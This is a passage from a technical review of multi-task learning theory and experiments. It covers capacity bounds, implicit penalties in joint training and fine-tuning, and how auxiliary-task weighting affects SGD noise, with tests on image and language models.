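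An engineer can't compute $\nu$ without knowing the true features, but can look for signs that one is missing. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025) studies tasks that arrive one at a time. For each new task, the algorithm checks whether some head on the current body has a low enough error. If none does, it gathers more examples of the task and retrains the body on them and on stored examples from earlier tasks that failed the check. The check requires knowing how noisy the labels are, because either noise or a missing feature could cause a high error. Wang and colleagues show that in linear regression with an unknown noise level, no test can reliably tell the two causes apart with fewer than a constant times $\sqrt d$ examples.

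### Why capacity matters

The example had ten features and 101 tasks, counting the end task. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, show that in a linear network with squared loss, joint training can minimize the total training error without transferring anything from the auxiliary tasks if the body has room for at least one feature per task, which here means 101. The body can then store each task's own least-squares solution as a separate feature, and each head can select the one for its task. Every task has the lowest training error it could have had alone, so no other setting has a lower total.

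Liu and colleagues restate this result for inputs that determine each least-squares solution uniquely. Every minimum of the joint loss then gives the end task the same predictor it would have had without auxiliary data, regardless of the auxiliary weights. With one auxiliary task, transfer occurs only when the body has width 1, which forces the two tasks' coefficients to be multiples of each other.

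For narrower bodies, Liu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the auxiliary tasks to help. All tasks share the same $N$ inputs, and the body has width $q$, which is at most the number of auxiliary tasks $T$. Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the tasks' true coefficients, with each auxiliary column multiplied by the square root of its weight. Its singular values $\sigma_1(W) \ge \sigma_2(W) \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the tasks use each successive shared direction. The theorem requires a signal-to-noise ratio $r$ above 1:

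$$\frac{\sigma_q(XW)-\sigma_{q+1}(XW)}{\|P_X Z\|} \ge r > 1$$

Here $X$ contains the inputs, $Z$ contains the label noise with the same weighting as $W$, and $P_X$ keeps only the part of the noise that a linear model can fit. The test error on the end task is then at most

$$U = a_1\,\sigma_{q+1}^2(W) + a_2\,\frac{\|w_{\text{end}}\|^2}{(r-1)^2} + \frac{a_3\,\sigma^2_{\text{end}}}{N}\left(\frac{d}{(r-1)^2}+q\right) + \sigma^2_{\text{end}}$$

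where $w_{\text{end}}$ is the end task's true coefficients and the factors $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ stay bounded when $N$ is much larger than $d$. Auxiliary tasks help if $U$ is below $\sigma^2_{\text{end}}\big(1+\frac{d}{N-d-1}\big)$, the test error of least squares on the end task alone.

The first term is the error from whatever doesn't fit into $q$ features. The second and third terms shrink as $r$ grows, until the variance is of order $q/N$ instead of $d/N$. Raising the weights of clean auxiliary tasks that resemble the end task can therefore help by leaving less out of the $q$ features and by increasing $r$.

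This agrees with the earlier count of coefficients. Suppose the tasks have equal weights, equal noise and coefficients of length 1, and spread evenly over exactly $q$ features, with $T$ much smaller than $d$. Then $\sigma_q(XW)$ is about $\sqrt{NT/q}$ and the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so $r^2$ is about $NT/(qd\sigma^2)$. The second term is then of order $\sigma^2 dq/(NT)$, the same as the error term for a body with $q$ features in Du and colleagues' bound.

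The theorem has a technical flaw. Its condition on $r$ must hold for every possible draw of the inputs and the noise, but Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so no $r$ above 1 qualifies. A version that allowed for rare large noise would probably look similar. In simulations with one auxiliary task and a body of width 1, the bound fell below the error of training alone as $r$ grew, and where it did, the actual error was lower too.

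### Networks wider than the number of tasks

Large networks have bodies far wider than the number of tasks they usually learn, yet auxiliary tasks still help them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their advice to limit capacity contrasts with the theory of over-parameterised models, which have more parameters than they need to fit the data. Their result, however, applies to a minimum of the training loss with no penalty on parameter size. Adding weight decay, a penalty of this kind, changes the conclusion.

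Du and colleagues analyse a linear body with as many features as auxiliary tasks, which is wide enough to store every solution separately. They add a penalty of $\frac12(\|B\|^2+\|W_h\|^2)$, where $W_h$ collects the heads and each squared norm is the sum of squared entries. The smallest penalty that can produce a given coefficient matrix $BW_h$ is the sum of that matrix's singular values. For two tasks with coefficients of length 1, this is 2 if the coefficients are at right angles and $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, if they are identical. The penalty is therefore lower when tasks share a feature, and the learner shares features where the data permit it.

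With this penalty, Du and colleagues again prove that all $nT$ auxiliary examples help train the body. They extend the result to two-layer neural networks, assuming that training finds the best solution and that the end task resembles a random mixture of the auxiliary tasks. So auxiliary tasks can help even when the body is wide, as long as something favours shared solutions over separate ones. Even without a penalty, the training procedure may favour solutions that reuse features.

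Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, measured how much capacity each task needs when tasks share. They built on the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable values with which a network reaches 90% of its normal accuracy. To measure it, an experimenter starts from random parameters and lets training move them only within a small random subspace. In the multitask version, the tasks jointly learn $k$ directions in parameter space, each described by $l$ numbers, and each task then chooses its position along those directions. With $T$ tasks, this takes

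$$\frac{lk}{T}+k$$

adjustable values per task. Like Du and colleagues' bound, the formula has a shared cost that the tasks divide among them and a separate cost for each task.

For 30 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with some pixels shuffled, separate training needed 400 values per task. Sharing, with $l=65$ and $k=10$, needed about 32. The saving was smallest, from 300 to 167 values per task, when the images stayed the same but the labels were permuted differently for each task.

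Fewer values make a model easier to compress, and short descriptions give bounds on test error. If the $T$ models together take $b$ bits to describe and each task has $n$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average test error is at most

$$\text{average training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2nT}}$$

The digit models took 2,831 bits to encode and were trained on 60,000 examples, so the bound adds about 0.13 to their training error of 0.10. This limits their error rate to 23%, compared with 61% for models trained separately, and a sharper version of the bound lowers the limit to 20%. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for deep multitask networks, meaning that they guaranteed an error rate below 100%. Some are still too loose to be very useful. For one set of image tasks with ten classes each, the sharper limit was 83%.

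Zakerinia and colleagues tested small convolutional networks, small fully connected networks and a vision transformer with about 5.5 million parameters, but no language models. Their only text data was product reviews that another model had already turned into lists of numbers. On those reviews, the upper limit on the error rate fell from 33% to 20%.

### Tests with language data

Wu and colleagues tested their capacity rule on six sentence-classification tasks with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Joint training worked best with a body of width 100, while the best separate models had a total width of 1,205. Joint training averaged 85.1% accuracy, against 82.6% for separate training, but accuracy fell by two points on one task and seven on another. The experiment doesn't test the prediction that very wide bodies transfer nothing, because the widest body had 500 features. The largest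 gains were on two sets of movie reviews that draw on the same collection of sentences, so some of the improvement may come from overlap between one task's training set and the other's test set.

They also found that differences between the tasks' inputs, as well as capacity, can be an obstacle. In their simulations, joint training could hurt the end task even when the two tasks had nearly the same coefficients, if their inputs varied mainly in different directions and the auxiliary task had too few examples. To align the inputs better, they inserted a trainable matrix for each task before the shared body. On five tasks from GLUE, a 2018 benchmark of language understanding, this raised the average score of BERT-large, a model from the same year, by 2.35 points and helped on seven of the ten pairs of tasks. BERT-large passes 1,024 features to its heads, so if the gain came from transfer, the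 width rule for linear networks doesn't apply to it. But the matrices also add parameters for each task, which could account for some of the gain.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Few-Shot Adaptation of Foundation Models via Multitask Finetuning*, apply the idea of diversity to models that already have a pre-trained body. They add a stage between pre-training and the end task, in which the model trains on several auxiliary tasks. If pre-training reaches a loss of $\epsilon_0$, their limit on the pre-trained body's shortfall on the end task is

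$$\frac1\nu\left[\frac{2\epsilon_0}{1-\tau}-L^*\right]+\omega$$

Here $\tau$ is the probability that two randomly drawn classes are the same, and $L^*$ is the lowest average loss that any body can reach on the auxiliary tasks. The consistency term $\omega$ is how much worse the best body for the auxiliary tasks does on the end task than the end task's own best body. With enough auxiliary data and a low enough training loss, the extra stage multiplies $\epsilon_0$ by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. That stage doesn't change $\omega$, so training longer on the wrong auxiliary tasks doesn't remove that part of the limit.

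There can be a trade-off between diversity and consistency. Xu and colleagues analyze a linear case in which the end task needs one feature and the auxiliary tasks cover $p$ features. If the needed feature is among them, $\nu$ is at least $0.83/(p-1)$ and $\omega$ is at most $1-1/\sqrt p$. Increasing $p$ from 2 to 10 lowers the guaranteed $\nu$ from 0.83 to 0.09 and raises the limit on $\omega$ from 0.29 to 0.68. If the needed feature is missing, $\nu$ goes to zero and the guarantee becomes uninformative. The best set of auxiliary tasks therefore covers the features the end task needs and few others. Their selection algorithm adds tasks in order of similarity to the end task and stops when another task would add little coverage.

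Most of the tests used image models, and the results support two of the theory's predictions. With 120,000 auxiliary examples in total, a vision transformer scored 75.6% whether the examples were split into 200 tasks of 600, 400 of 300 or 800 of 150. This fits the claim that all auxiliary examples count equally towards learning the body, although all the tasks came from the same pool of classes, so even 200 of them were probably diverse. The theory also predicts that less relevant data does harm, and adding ImageNet photographs to auxiliary data that matched the end task lowered accuracy by one to four points, depending on the model.

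In the language test, Xu and colleagues used RoBERTa-large on 14 data sets, with 16 labelled examples per class. They phrased each task as a sentence with a masked word, and the model's prediction for that word served as its answer. For each task, the auxiliary tasks came from the other data sets. The table averages scores across data sets, combining accuracy, F1 and a correlation measure.

| Training before the end task | Eight single-sentence tasks | Six sentence-pair tasks |
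|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| Auxiliary tasks without selection | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Auxiliary tasks chosen by the algorithm | 73.2 | 73.1 |

All six sentence-pair tasks improved without selection, and five of the eight single-sentence tasks got worse, mostly by small amounts. Many of the pair tasks involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another or means the same thing, so they plausibly need similar features. This explanation fits the theory, but nobody measured $\nu$ or $\omega$ for these tasks. The selection algorithm, which relies on rough substitutes for these quantities, raised scores on eight data sets and lowered them on six.

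In RTE, one of the pair tasks, the model must decide whether a sentence follows from a short passage. RoBERTa-large scored 69.1% after fine-tuning on RTE labels alone. After training on the auxiliary tasks, it scored 74.0% with or without RTE labels. A shared body alone cannot explain the score without RTE labels, because in the theory each new task's head has to be learned from that task's own labels. But when the model answers by predicting a masked word, the tasks share the head too, so the model had probably also learned much of the answer rule from the auxiliary tasks.

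A shared representation also doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will use it. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that models trained on many tasks developed a common representation of the same underlying facts. But some models generalised worse after fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks than after fine-tuning on the best single task in it. This happened when the mixture included a task that, when trained alone, produced a representation unlike the others'. The paper suggests that gradient descent on such tasks may store new information in parts of the network that the other tasks don't use.

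## How an auxiliary task biases which features are reused

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the end task in many ways, and these fits can give different predictions on new examples. Lippl and Lindsey analyse how auxiliary training affects which fit the network learns, assuming it fits both tasks' training data perfectly. Unlike Wu and colleagues' capacity result for linear networks, their account doesn't need a narrow body to force the tasks to share features, because a bias towards small weights already favours sharing.

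### Features in a diagonal linear network

Most of the theory concerns diagonal linear networks, in which every input number counts as one feature. The body multiplies feature $x_j$ by its own weight $w_j$, the head multiplies the result by $v_j$, and the network adds everything up:

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j w_j x_j = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

(The full model has two copies of each weight, one for positive and one for negative coefficients.)

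This network can compute the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but the size of its initial weights affects which coefficients gradient descent finds. It finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients when the initial weights are large, and the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values when they are very small. Suppose the coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ both fit the data. The squares add up to 1 for both vectors, but the absolute values add up to 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Very small initial weights therefore favour the first vector, which is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero.

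### The penalty in joint training

In joint training, each feature has one body weight and two head weights. Its coefficients are $a_j = w_j v_j^{\text{aux}}$ for the auxiliary task and $b_j = w_j v_j^{\text{end}}$ for the end task. Lippl and Lindsey look for the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit both tasks. For given $a_j$ and $b_j$, the weights of one feature contribute

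$$w_j^2 + \frac{a_j^2+b_j^2}{w_j^2}$$

to that sum. This is smallest when $w_j^2 = \sqrt{a_j^2+b_j^2}$, so over all features the penalty is

$$2\sum_j \sqrt{a_j^2+b_j^2}$$

Statisticians call this a group lasso. The auxiliary weight $\lambda$ doesn't appear in it, because the network fits both tasks exactly whatever $\lambda$ is.

Suppose the auxiliary task has coefficients $(1,0)$ on two features that are equal in every end-task training example. The end-task coefficients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ fit equally well. When the network learns the end task alone, the penalty is 2 for either choice. In joint training, the penalty is $2\sqrt2$, about 2.83, if both tasks use the first feature, and 4 if they use different ones. Joint training therefore leads the network to use the first feature for the end task. This lowers the test error if the end task depends on the first feature and raises it if the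 end task depends on the second.

### The penalty in fine-tuning

Pre-training from very small weights leaves feature $j$ with a body weight of size $\sqrt{|a_j|}$. Lippl and Lindsey then reset every head weight to a constant $\gamma$, adjust the two copies so that the network's output starts at zero, and train the body and head on the end task. Gradient descent with very small steps finds the fit that minimises

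$$\sum_j (|a_j|+\gamma^2)\; q\!\left(\frac{2b_j}{|a_j|+\gamma^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\text{arcsinh}(z/2)$$

Nobody adds this penalty to the loss. It describes what gradient descent does anyway, and for diagonal networks it is a proved result.

With $\gamma = 0$, the penalty for using a feature is close to $b_j^2/|a_j|$ if the feature was much stronger in pre-training than the end task needs. If it was much weaker, the penalty is close to $2|b_j|\big(\ln(2|b_j|/|a_j|)-1\big)$, which keeps growing as $a_j$ shrinks. The table gives the penalty for an end-task coefficient of 1 at four auxiliary strengths. For joint training, it gives the increase in the penalty when the end task starts to use the feature. A feature that pre-training left unused has a penalty like the one in the last row, because real initial weights are small but not zero.

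| Auxiliary coefficient | Cost, joint training | Cost, fine-tuning | Exponent, joint training | Exponent, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 4.19 | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 13.2 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Joint training and fine-tuning both penalize a feature less when the auxiliary task uses it strongly. The penalty for a feature the auxiliary task doesn't use is about 2.4 times that for a feature with an auxiliary coefficient of 1 in joint training, and about 14 times in fine-tuning, so fine-tuning has the stronger bias towards reuse in diagonal networks.

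### The trade-off between reuse and sparsity

The exponent is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the end-task coefficient $b$ rises by 1%. The penalty favours sparse solutions when the exponent is 1 and it behaves like $|b|$, but not when the exponent is 2 and it behaves like $b^2$.

Let the reuse strength be the percentage by which the cost falls when the auxiliary coefficient $a$ rises by 1%. Lippl and Lindsey prove that

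$$\text{exponent} = 1 + \text{reuse strength}$$

The relation follows from how the penalties scale. With $\gamma=0$, doubling both $a$ and $b$ doubles the cost, so raising both by 1% must raise it by 1%. A feature therefore can't have the strongest bias towards sparsity (exponent 1) and the strongest bias towards reuse (reuse strength 1) at once. (At equal coefficients the relation gives fine-tuning a reuse strength of 0.89, although the paper's text describes it as near zero.)

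When pre-trained features have intermediate strength, fine-tuning is biased both toward reusing them and toward using only a few of them. Lippl and Lindsey call this the nested feature selection regime. If every pre-trained feature has strength 1, using four of them with coefficient 0.5 each incurs a fine-tuning penalty only 5% larger than using one with coefficient 1. If their strength is 0.1, the penalty is 43% larger, but the penalty for using a pre-trained feature is still only a third of that for a feature unused in pre-training.

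An engineer can reach this regime by shrinking the pre-trained weights before fine-tuning. A feature's body weight is $\sqrt{|a_j|}$, so multiplying it by 0.32 lowers the feature's strength from 1 to about 0.1.

The regime is much narrower in joint training than in fine-tuning. In joint training with an end-task coefficient of 1, the exponent lies between 1.2 and 1.8 for auxiliary coefficients from about 0.2 to 1.3, roughly a sixfold range. In fine-tuning, it lies in the same interval for coefficients from about 0.005 to 0.63, more than a hundredfold range. At an auxiliary strength of 0.1, joint training strongly favours sparse solutions, but the penalty for reusing a feature is only 9% lower than for starting a new one. The body must also support the auxiliary task throughout joint training, so it can't drop the features that the end task doesn't need.

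### Features that are correlated but not identical

In a diagonal network, two tasks use either the same feature or different ones. In a network with a hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, they can also use features that are similar but not identical. Each unit responds to a direction in the input, and fine-tuning can rotate that direction. Joint training can't share a unit between two directions, so it needs a separate unit for each and gains nothing when the directions are similar.

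For fine-tuning, Lippl and Lindsey look for the fit that changes the weights least, measured by the sum of squared changes. If a unit had strength $a$ after pre-training and needs strength $b$ for the end task, and the cosine similarity between its old and new directions is $\rho$, its cost with $\gamma=0$ is

$$\min_{u>0}\left[\left(\frac{b}{u}\right)^2 + u^2 + a - 2u\rho\sqrt{a}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the new length of the unit's body weights and $b/u$ is its new head weight. The last three terms are the squared distance that the body weights have moved.

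| End-task strength (pre-trained strength 1) | Same direction | Similarity 0.9 | New unit, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the end task needs a unit as strong as the pre-trained one, the penalty for rotating the pre-trained unit's weight vector is less than half the penalty for building a new unit. This advantage disappears when the end task needs only a tenth of that strength, because the network would have to rotate a long weight vector to produce a small effect.

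The penalty for ReLU networks is less well established than the one for diagonal networks. Lippl and Lindsey derive it by explicitly penalising changes in the weights, because the corresponding result is much harder to derive for gradient descent. The same difficulty arises for joint training in both kinds of network. Explicit penalties are a plausible substitute, especially since engineers often use weight decay, but gradient descent in a ReLU network need not minimise any penalty of this form.

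### Tests on artificial tasks

To test these predictions, Lippl and Lindsey trained new networks on labels generated from known "teacher" functions. Most experiments used 1,024 auxiliary examples and a varying number of end-task examples. The diagonal networks had 1,000 inputs, and most of their tasks used 40 features. The ReLU networks had 15 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, and mostly learned from teachers with up to six units.

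| Relation between the tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| No shared features | Joint training and fine-tuning both learned faster when the end task used fewer features |
| All features shared | Both beat training on the end task alone |
| Some features shared (20 or 30 of 40 in diagonal networks) | Both beat training alone, and also beat training a new head on a frozen body |
| End task uses a subset of the auxiliary features | Diagonal networks gained little from a smaller subset, unless the experimenters shrank the weights before fine-tuning. ReLU networks gained in fine-tuning without shrinking, but not in joint training |
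| Directions with similarity 0.9 (ReLU only) | Fine-tuning beat training alone. Joint training did so only with few end-task examples |

The results on tasks that share only some features distinguish this theory from one in which the body is fixed after pre-training. A frozen body can't learn the missing features, whereas fine-tuning reused the old features and added a few new ones. When the ReLU tasks shared every feature, freezing the body worked even better than fine-tuning. This is also consistent with the theory, because the body had nothing left to learn.

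In ReLU networks, fine-tuning also failed to benefit from correlated features when the end task needed them at a much lower strength, as the penalty predicts. The subset result is weaker evidence for the ReLU penalty because Lippl and Lindsey had already seen that behaviour when they derived the penalty, as they acknowledge.

The experiments also suggest when to prefer each method. Joint training beat fine-tuning in ReLU networks when the features were identical and there were few end-task examples, whereas fine-tuning did better with correlated features. In an earlier version of the work, *Implicit regularization of multi-task learning and finetuning in overparameterized neural networks*, Lippl and Lindsey report that joint training generalised better with comparatively little end-task data and fine-tuning with more, including in a deep image network. Dery and colleagues' results with the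 already pre-trained RoBERTa are consistent with joint training's advantage when end-task data is limited.

### Weight rescaling in image networks

Lippl and Lindsey ran a more realistic test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The end task was to tell two randomly chosen classes apart, and the auxiliary task was to classify the other 98. They used an 18-layer convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a seven-layer Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

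In the ResNet, joint training and fine-tuning beat training on the end task alone, and multiplying the pre-trained weights by a factor below 1 improved fine-tuning further. A factor of 0.5 also helped in all three additional tests with networks pre-trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, VGG11 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the image dataset STL-10. In the Vision Transformer, scaling the pre-trained weights up or down lowered accuracy, and joint training did no better than training on the end task alone.

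Lippl and Lindsey explain the difference by saying that the transformer was already in the nested regime. On accuracy alone this would be hard to refute, because the theory for shallow networks doesn't predict the right factor for a deep one. They therefore measured the representations too. The participation ratio estimates how many directions a representation uses:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i s_i\big)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

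where $s_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Ten equally strong directions give 10, and a single dominant direction gives about 1. A second measure estimates how many directions two representations share. In the nested regime, fine-tuning should reduce the number of directions, and nearly all of those that remain should come from pre-training.

The ResNet showed this pattern only after its weights had shrunk, when its accuracy also improved. The transformer showed signs of it without rescaling, and shrinking its weights sharply reduced the number of shared directions. These results are better support than the accuracies, but they don't prove that the penalty caused the fall in dimension.

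### How the starting weights change the result

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the diagonal theory to initial weights of any size, which makes the exact trade-off a limiting case. In general, the exponent minus the reuse strength can lie anywhere between 1 and 2, so a network can also end up with neither bias. In Lippl and Lindsey's formula, for example, if $\gamma^2$ is much larger than every $|a_j|$, the penalty is about $b_j^2/\gamma^2$, and pre-training has no influence on which features fine-tuning uses.

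Anguita and colleagues also find that the best regime depends on which features the end task needs. When it needs the same features as pre-training, a strong bias towards reuse without sparsity works best. When it needs only a small subset of those features, an intermediate regime is best, and when it needs entirely new ones, a sparse bias that does not depend on pre-training is best. The regime is largely determined by the balance between layers. Smaller initial weights in the early layers make fine-tuning sparser and less dependent on pre-training. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with fifty random choices of the two end-task classes, smaller early-layer weights generally improved fine-tuning, though the differences between individual settings were not always consistent.

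Both theories reset the network's output to zero before fine-tuning, which resembles attaching a new head. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) keeps the pre-trained predictor instead. This is closer to Xu and colleagues' experiments, in which RoBERTa still answered by predicting a masked word. As the difference in size between the two layers' weights goes to zero, the penalty depends on the signs of the pre-trained coefficients but not their sizes. The penalty is $|b_j|$ for a new feature, while for a pre-trained feature it is zero if the coefficient keeps its sign and $2|b_j|$ if the sign changes.

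Without label noise, the number of end-task examples that suffices to recover the right coefficients is then of order

$$s + f + m\log d$$

where $s$ is the number of features the end task uses, $f$ the number of irrelevant features inherited from pre-training, $m$ the number of useful features that are missing or have the wrong sign, and $d$ the number of inputs. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $s = 40$, this is about 316 if pre-training supplies nothing, leaving aside constants. It falls to 109 if pre-training supplies 30 of the 40 features with the right signs, and returns to 316 if all 30 signs are wrong. Inheriting 100 irrelevant features adds 100.

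This penalty doesn't favour a sparse subset of the inherited features, because it is zero for any of them that keeps its sign. With noisy labels, irrelevant inherited features can remain after fine-tuning even if training stops at the ideal moment. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always produce nested feature selection, even in diagonal networks.

### Evidence from language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested these penalties directly in a pre-trained language model. The closest experiment is by Anguita and colleagues, who pre-trained a transformer with one hidden layer on modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number. The architecture resembles a language model's, but the data contain no language. The six pre-training tasks were addition and multiplication with each of the divisors 33, 145 and 194. Over 25 random seeds, starting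 with smaller embedding weights generally lowered the error after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. Fine-tuning was harder for divisors that shared no prime factor with the original three.

Studies of real language models offer indirect evidence. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tuned two Qwen models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and mapped the activations before and after tuning onto a common set of features. Most features were about equally strong before and after, both with supervised tuning on worked solutions and with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. But supervised tuning quickly added many specialised features. *Less is More* (2025) found that fine-tuning RoBERTa on a data set lowered the local dimension of its representations on that data set but not on others. Both findings are compatible with reusing a subset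 of the pre-trained features. Testing the penalties would require varying the strength of those features before fine-tuning, which neither study did.

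## Gradient noise, gradient conflict and the path of training

Lippl and Lindsey's theory explains which solution training reaches when many fit the data. Milanesio and colleagues study a case with a single best solution, which the auxiliary task does not change. The task can still lower the error because it changes how close to that solution SGD settles.

With a constant learning rate (the step size of SGD), the weights never stop moving around the solution, because each step follows the gradient on one noisy example. How far they stray depends on how strongly the average gradient pulls them back and how much noise each step adds, and an auxiliary task changes both.

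### A teacher with two outputs

A student network with $K$ hidden units has one output for each task:

$$y_{\text{end}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^K v_j\, g(h_j), \qquad y_{\text{aux}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^K u_j\, g(h_j), \qquad h_j = \frac{w_j\cdot x}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $x$ is a list of $N$ Gaussian numbers, $w_j$ holds the weights of hidden unit $j$, and $g$ is the activation function. A teacher network of the same size and form produces the labels, and each label has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The student trains on a fresh example at every step, using squared error with auxiliary weight $\lambda$.

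Milanesio and colleagues fix the output weights $v$ and $u$ at the teacher's values, give them equal length, and train only the hidden layer. The teacher's hidden weights are optimal for both tasks, so changing $\lambda$ does not change the solution. Examples never repeat, so the student cannot overfit and there is no variance from a finite training set. The correlation $\rho$, the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $u$, fully describes how the tasks are related.

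They call their error measure the generalization error, but they compute it against noise-free labels, which makes it the excess risk.

### The best weight in a linear network

If $g(h)=h$, the network is linear. Training on the end task alone with a small learning rate $\mu$ then leaves an excess risk of $\varepsilon_0 = \mu\sigma^2\|v\|^2/2$. With the auxiliary task it becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0} = 1-\rho^2\,\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1+\lambda} = 1 - \underbrace{\rho^2\,\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}_{\text{extra pull}} + \underbrace{\rho^2\,\frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda}}_{\text{extra noise}}$$

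The extra pull is the only effect when the auxiliary labels have no noise, and the last term is the damage from noise in those labels. Auxiliary examples change the hidden weights along $u$, and only the part of that change along $v$ affects the end-task prediction, so both terms have the same factor $\rho^2$. The correlation therefore determines the size of the largest possible gain but not which weight achieves it.

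The derivative of $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ is zero when $\lambda^2+2\lambda-1=0$, which gives

$$\lambda^* = \sqrt2-1 \approx 0.414$$

The excess risk then falls by $(3-2\sqrt2)\rho^2$. That is about 17% at a correlation of 1 and about 4% at 0.5.

At equal weights the two terms cancel. This is easiest to see at $\rho=1$, where the auxiliary task is the end task with a second, independently noisy label. Averaging the two labels halves the noise variance, but adding the two losses instead of averaging them doubles the gradient, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The excess risk is proportional to the product of the noise variance and the learning rate, so it is unchanged. Still at $\rho=1$, raising the auxiliary weight to $\lambda=2$ makes the excess risk two thirds higher than without the auxiliary task.

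The result depends on holding the learning rate fixed. If both losses have a weight of one half, the excess risk is half of $\varepsilon_0$ at every correlation, including zero. With an unrelated task, the whole improvement comes from halving the end task's learning rate, which requires no auxiliary labels. The 17% gain has the same weakness, because training on the end task alone with a 17% lower learning rate reaches the same excess risk, only more slowly. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each method.

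Auxiliary labels should get more weight when they are less noisy. If their noise has $r$ times the standard deviation of the end task's noise, the best weight is $\sqrt{1+1/r^2}-1$.

| Noise ratio $r$ | Best weight | Gain at correlation 1 | Gain at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 38% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 17% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 6% | 1% |

Adding a second auxiliary task doubles the gain if it is uncorrelated with the first and equally correlated with the end task. But two uncorrelated tasks can't both have a correlation above 0.71 with the end task, so with equal noise the total gain still can't exceed 17%.

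These are percentages of a small excess risk. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $\|v\|^2=4$, the excess risk is 2% of the label-noise variance, so removing 17% of the excess risk would lower the error on noisy test labels by about a third of one percent.

### Non-linear networks

For other activation functions, Milanesio and colleagues describe how the weights fluctuate around the solution. Let $C$ be the covariance of those fluctuations, $H$ the curvature of the loss at the solution and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the gradient noise. One step of SGD removes about $\mu(HC+CH)$ from $C$ and adds $\mu^2\Sigma$. When the two balance,

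$$HC+CH=\mu\Sigma$$

This is a Lyapunov equation. For a single weight it reduces to $C=\mu\Sigma/(2H)$, so the fluctuations $C$ grow with the noise $\Sigma$ and the learning rate $\mu$, and shrink as the pull $H$ gets stronger.

For a large number of inputs, the equation shrinks to one about $K\times K$ matrices:

$$(P_{\text{end}}+\lambda P_{\text{aux}})\tilde C+\tilde C(P_{\text{end}}+\lambda P_{\text{aux}})=\mu\sigma^2(P_{\text{end}}+\lambda^2P_{\text{aux}})$$

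The entries of $P_{\text{end}}$ are $v_iv_j\,\mathbb E[g'(h_i)g'(h_j)]$, and those of $P_{\text{aux}}$ have $u$ in place of $v$. The excess risk on the end task is the trace of $P_{\text{end}}\tilde C$. The auxiliary task's pull is proportional to its weight $\lambda$, and its noise is proportional to $\lambda^2$. Cutting the weight from 1 to one half therefore halves the pull but reduces the noise to a quarter, which is why modest weights work best.

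At $\lambda=1$ the same sum of matrices appears on both sides of the equation, and $\tilde C$ is a multiple of the identity. Equal weights therefore give no gain, whatever the activation function. Taking the trace of the equation gives $\varepsilon_{\text{end}}+\lambda\varepsilon_{\text{aux}}=\varepsilon_0(1+\lambda^2)$ for any correlation.

The rest of the linear result doesn't carry over, because the gain no longer depends on $\rho$ alone. For example, the end task might add the outputs of two ReLU units while the auxiliary task subtracts one from the other. The correlation is zero, so a linear network would gain nothing, but the equation gives a gain of about 13% for the ReLU network at a weight of 0.39. A linear network can get the end task right with both hidden units wrong, as long as their sum is correct. The ReLU network has to get both units right, and the auxiliary labels help it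 do so.

Milanesio and colleagues solved the equation for randomly drawn output weights. The best auxiliary weight was always below 0.414 with a smooth S-shaped activation, but was sometimes higher with ReLU. Their proof that it stays below 0.5 covers only the case where $P_{\text{end}}$ and $P_{\text{aux}}$ commute. Simulations matched the theory for learning rates up to about 0.01 and departed from it as the rate approached 1.

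One of their side experiments may matter more in practice than the main result. For each of 30 teachers, they trained 30 students from different random initial weights, using the S-shaped activation. Of the 900 runs, 457 reached the predicted error without an auxiliary task, compared with 825 when the auxiliary weight was 0.414. They call this analysis preliminary, and some of the failed runs may only have been slow.

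### What remains as the learning rate falls

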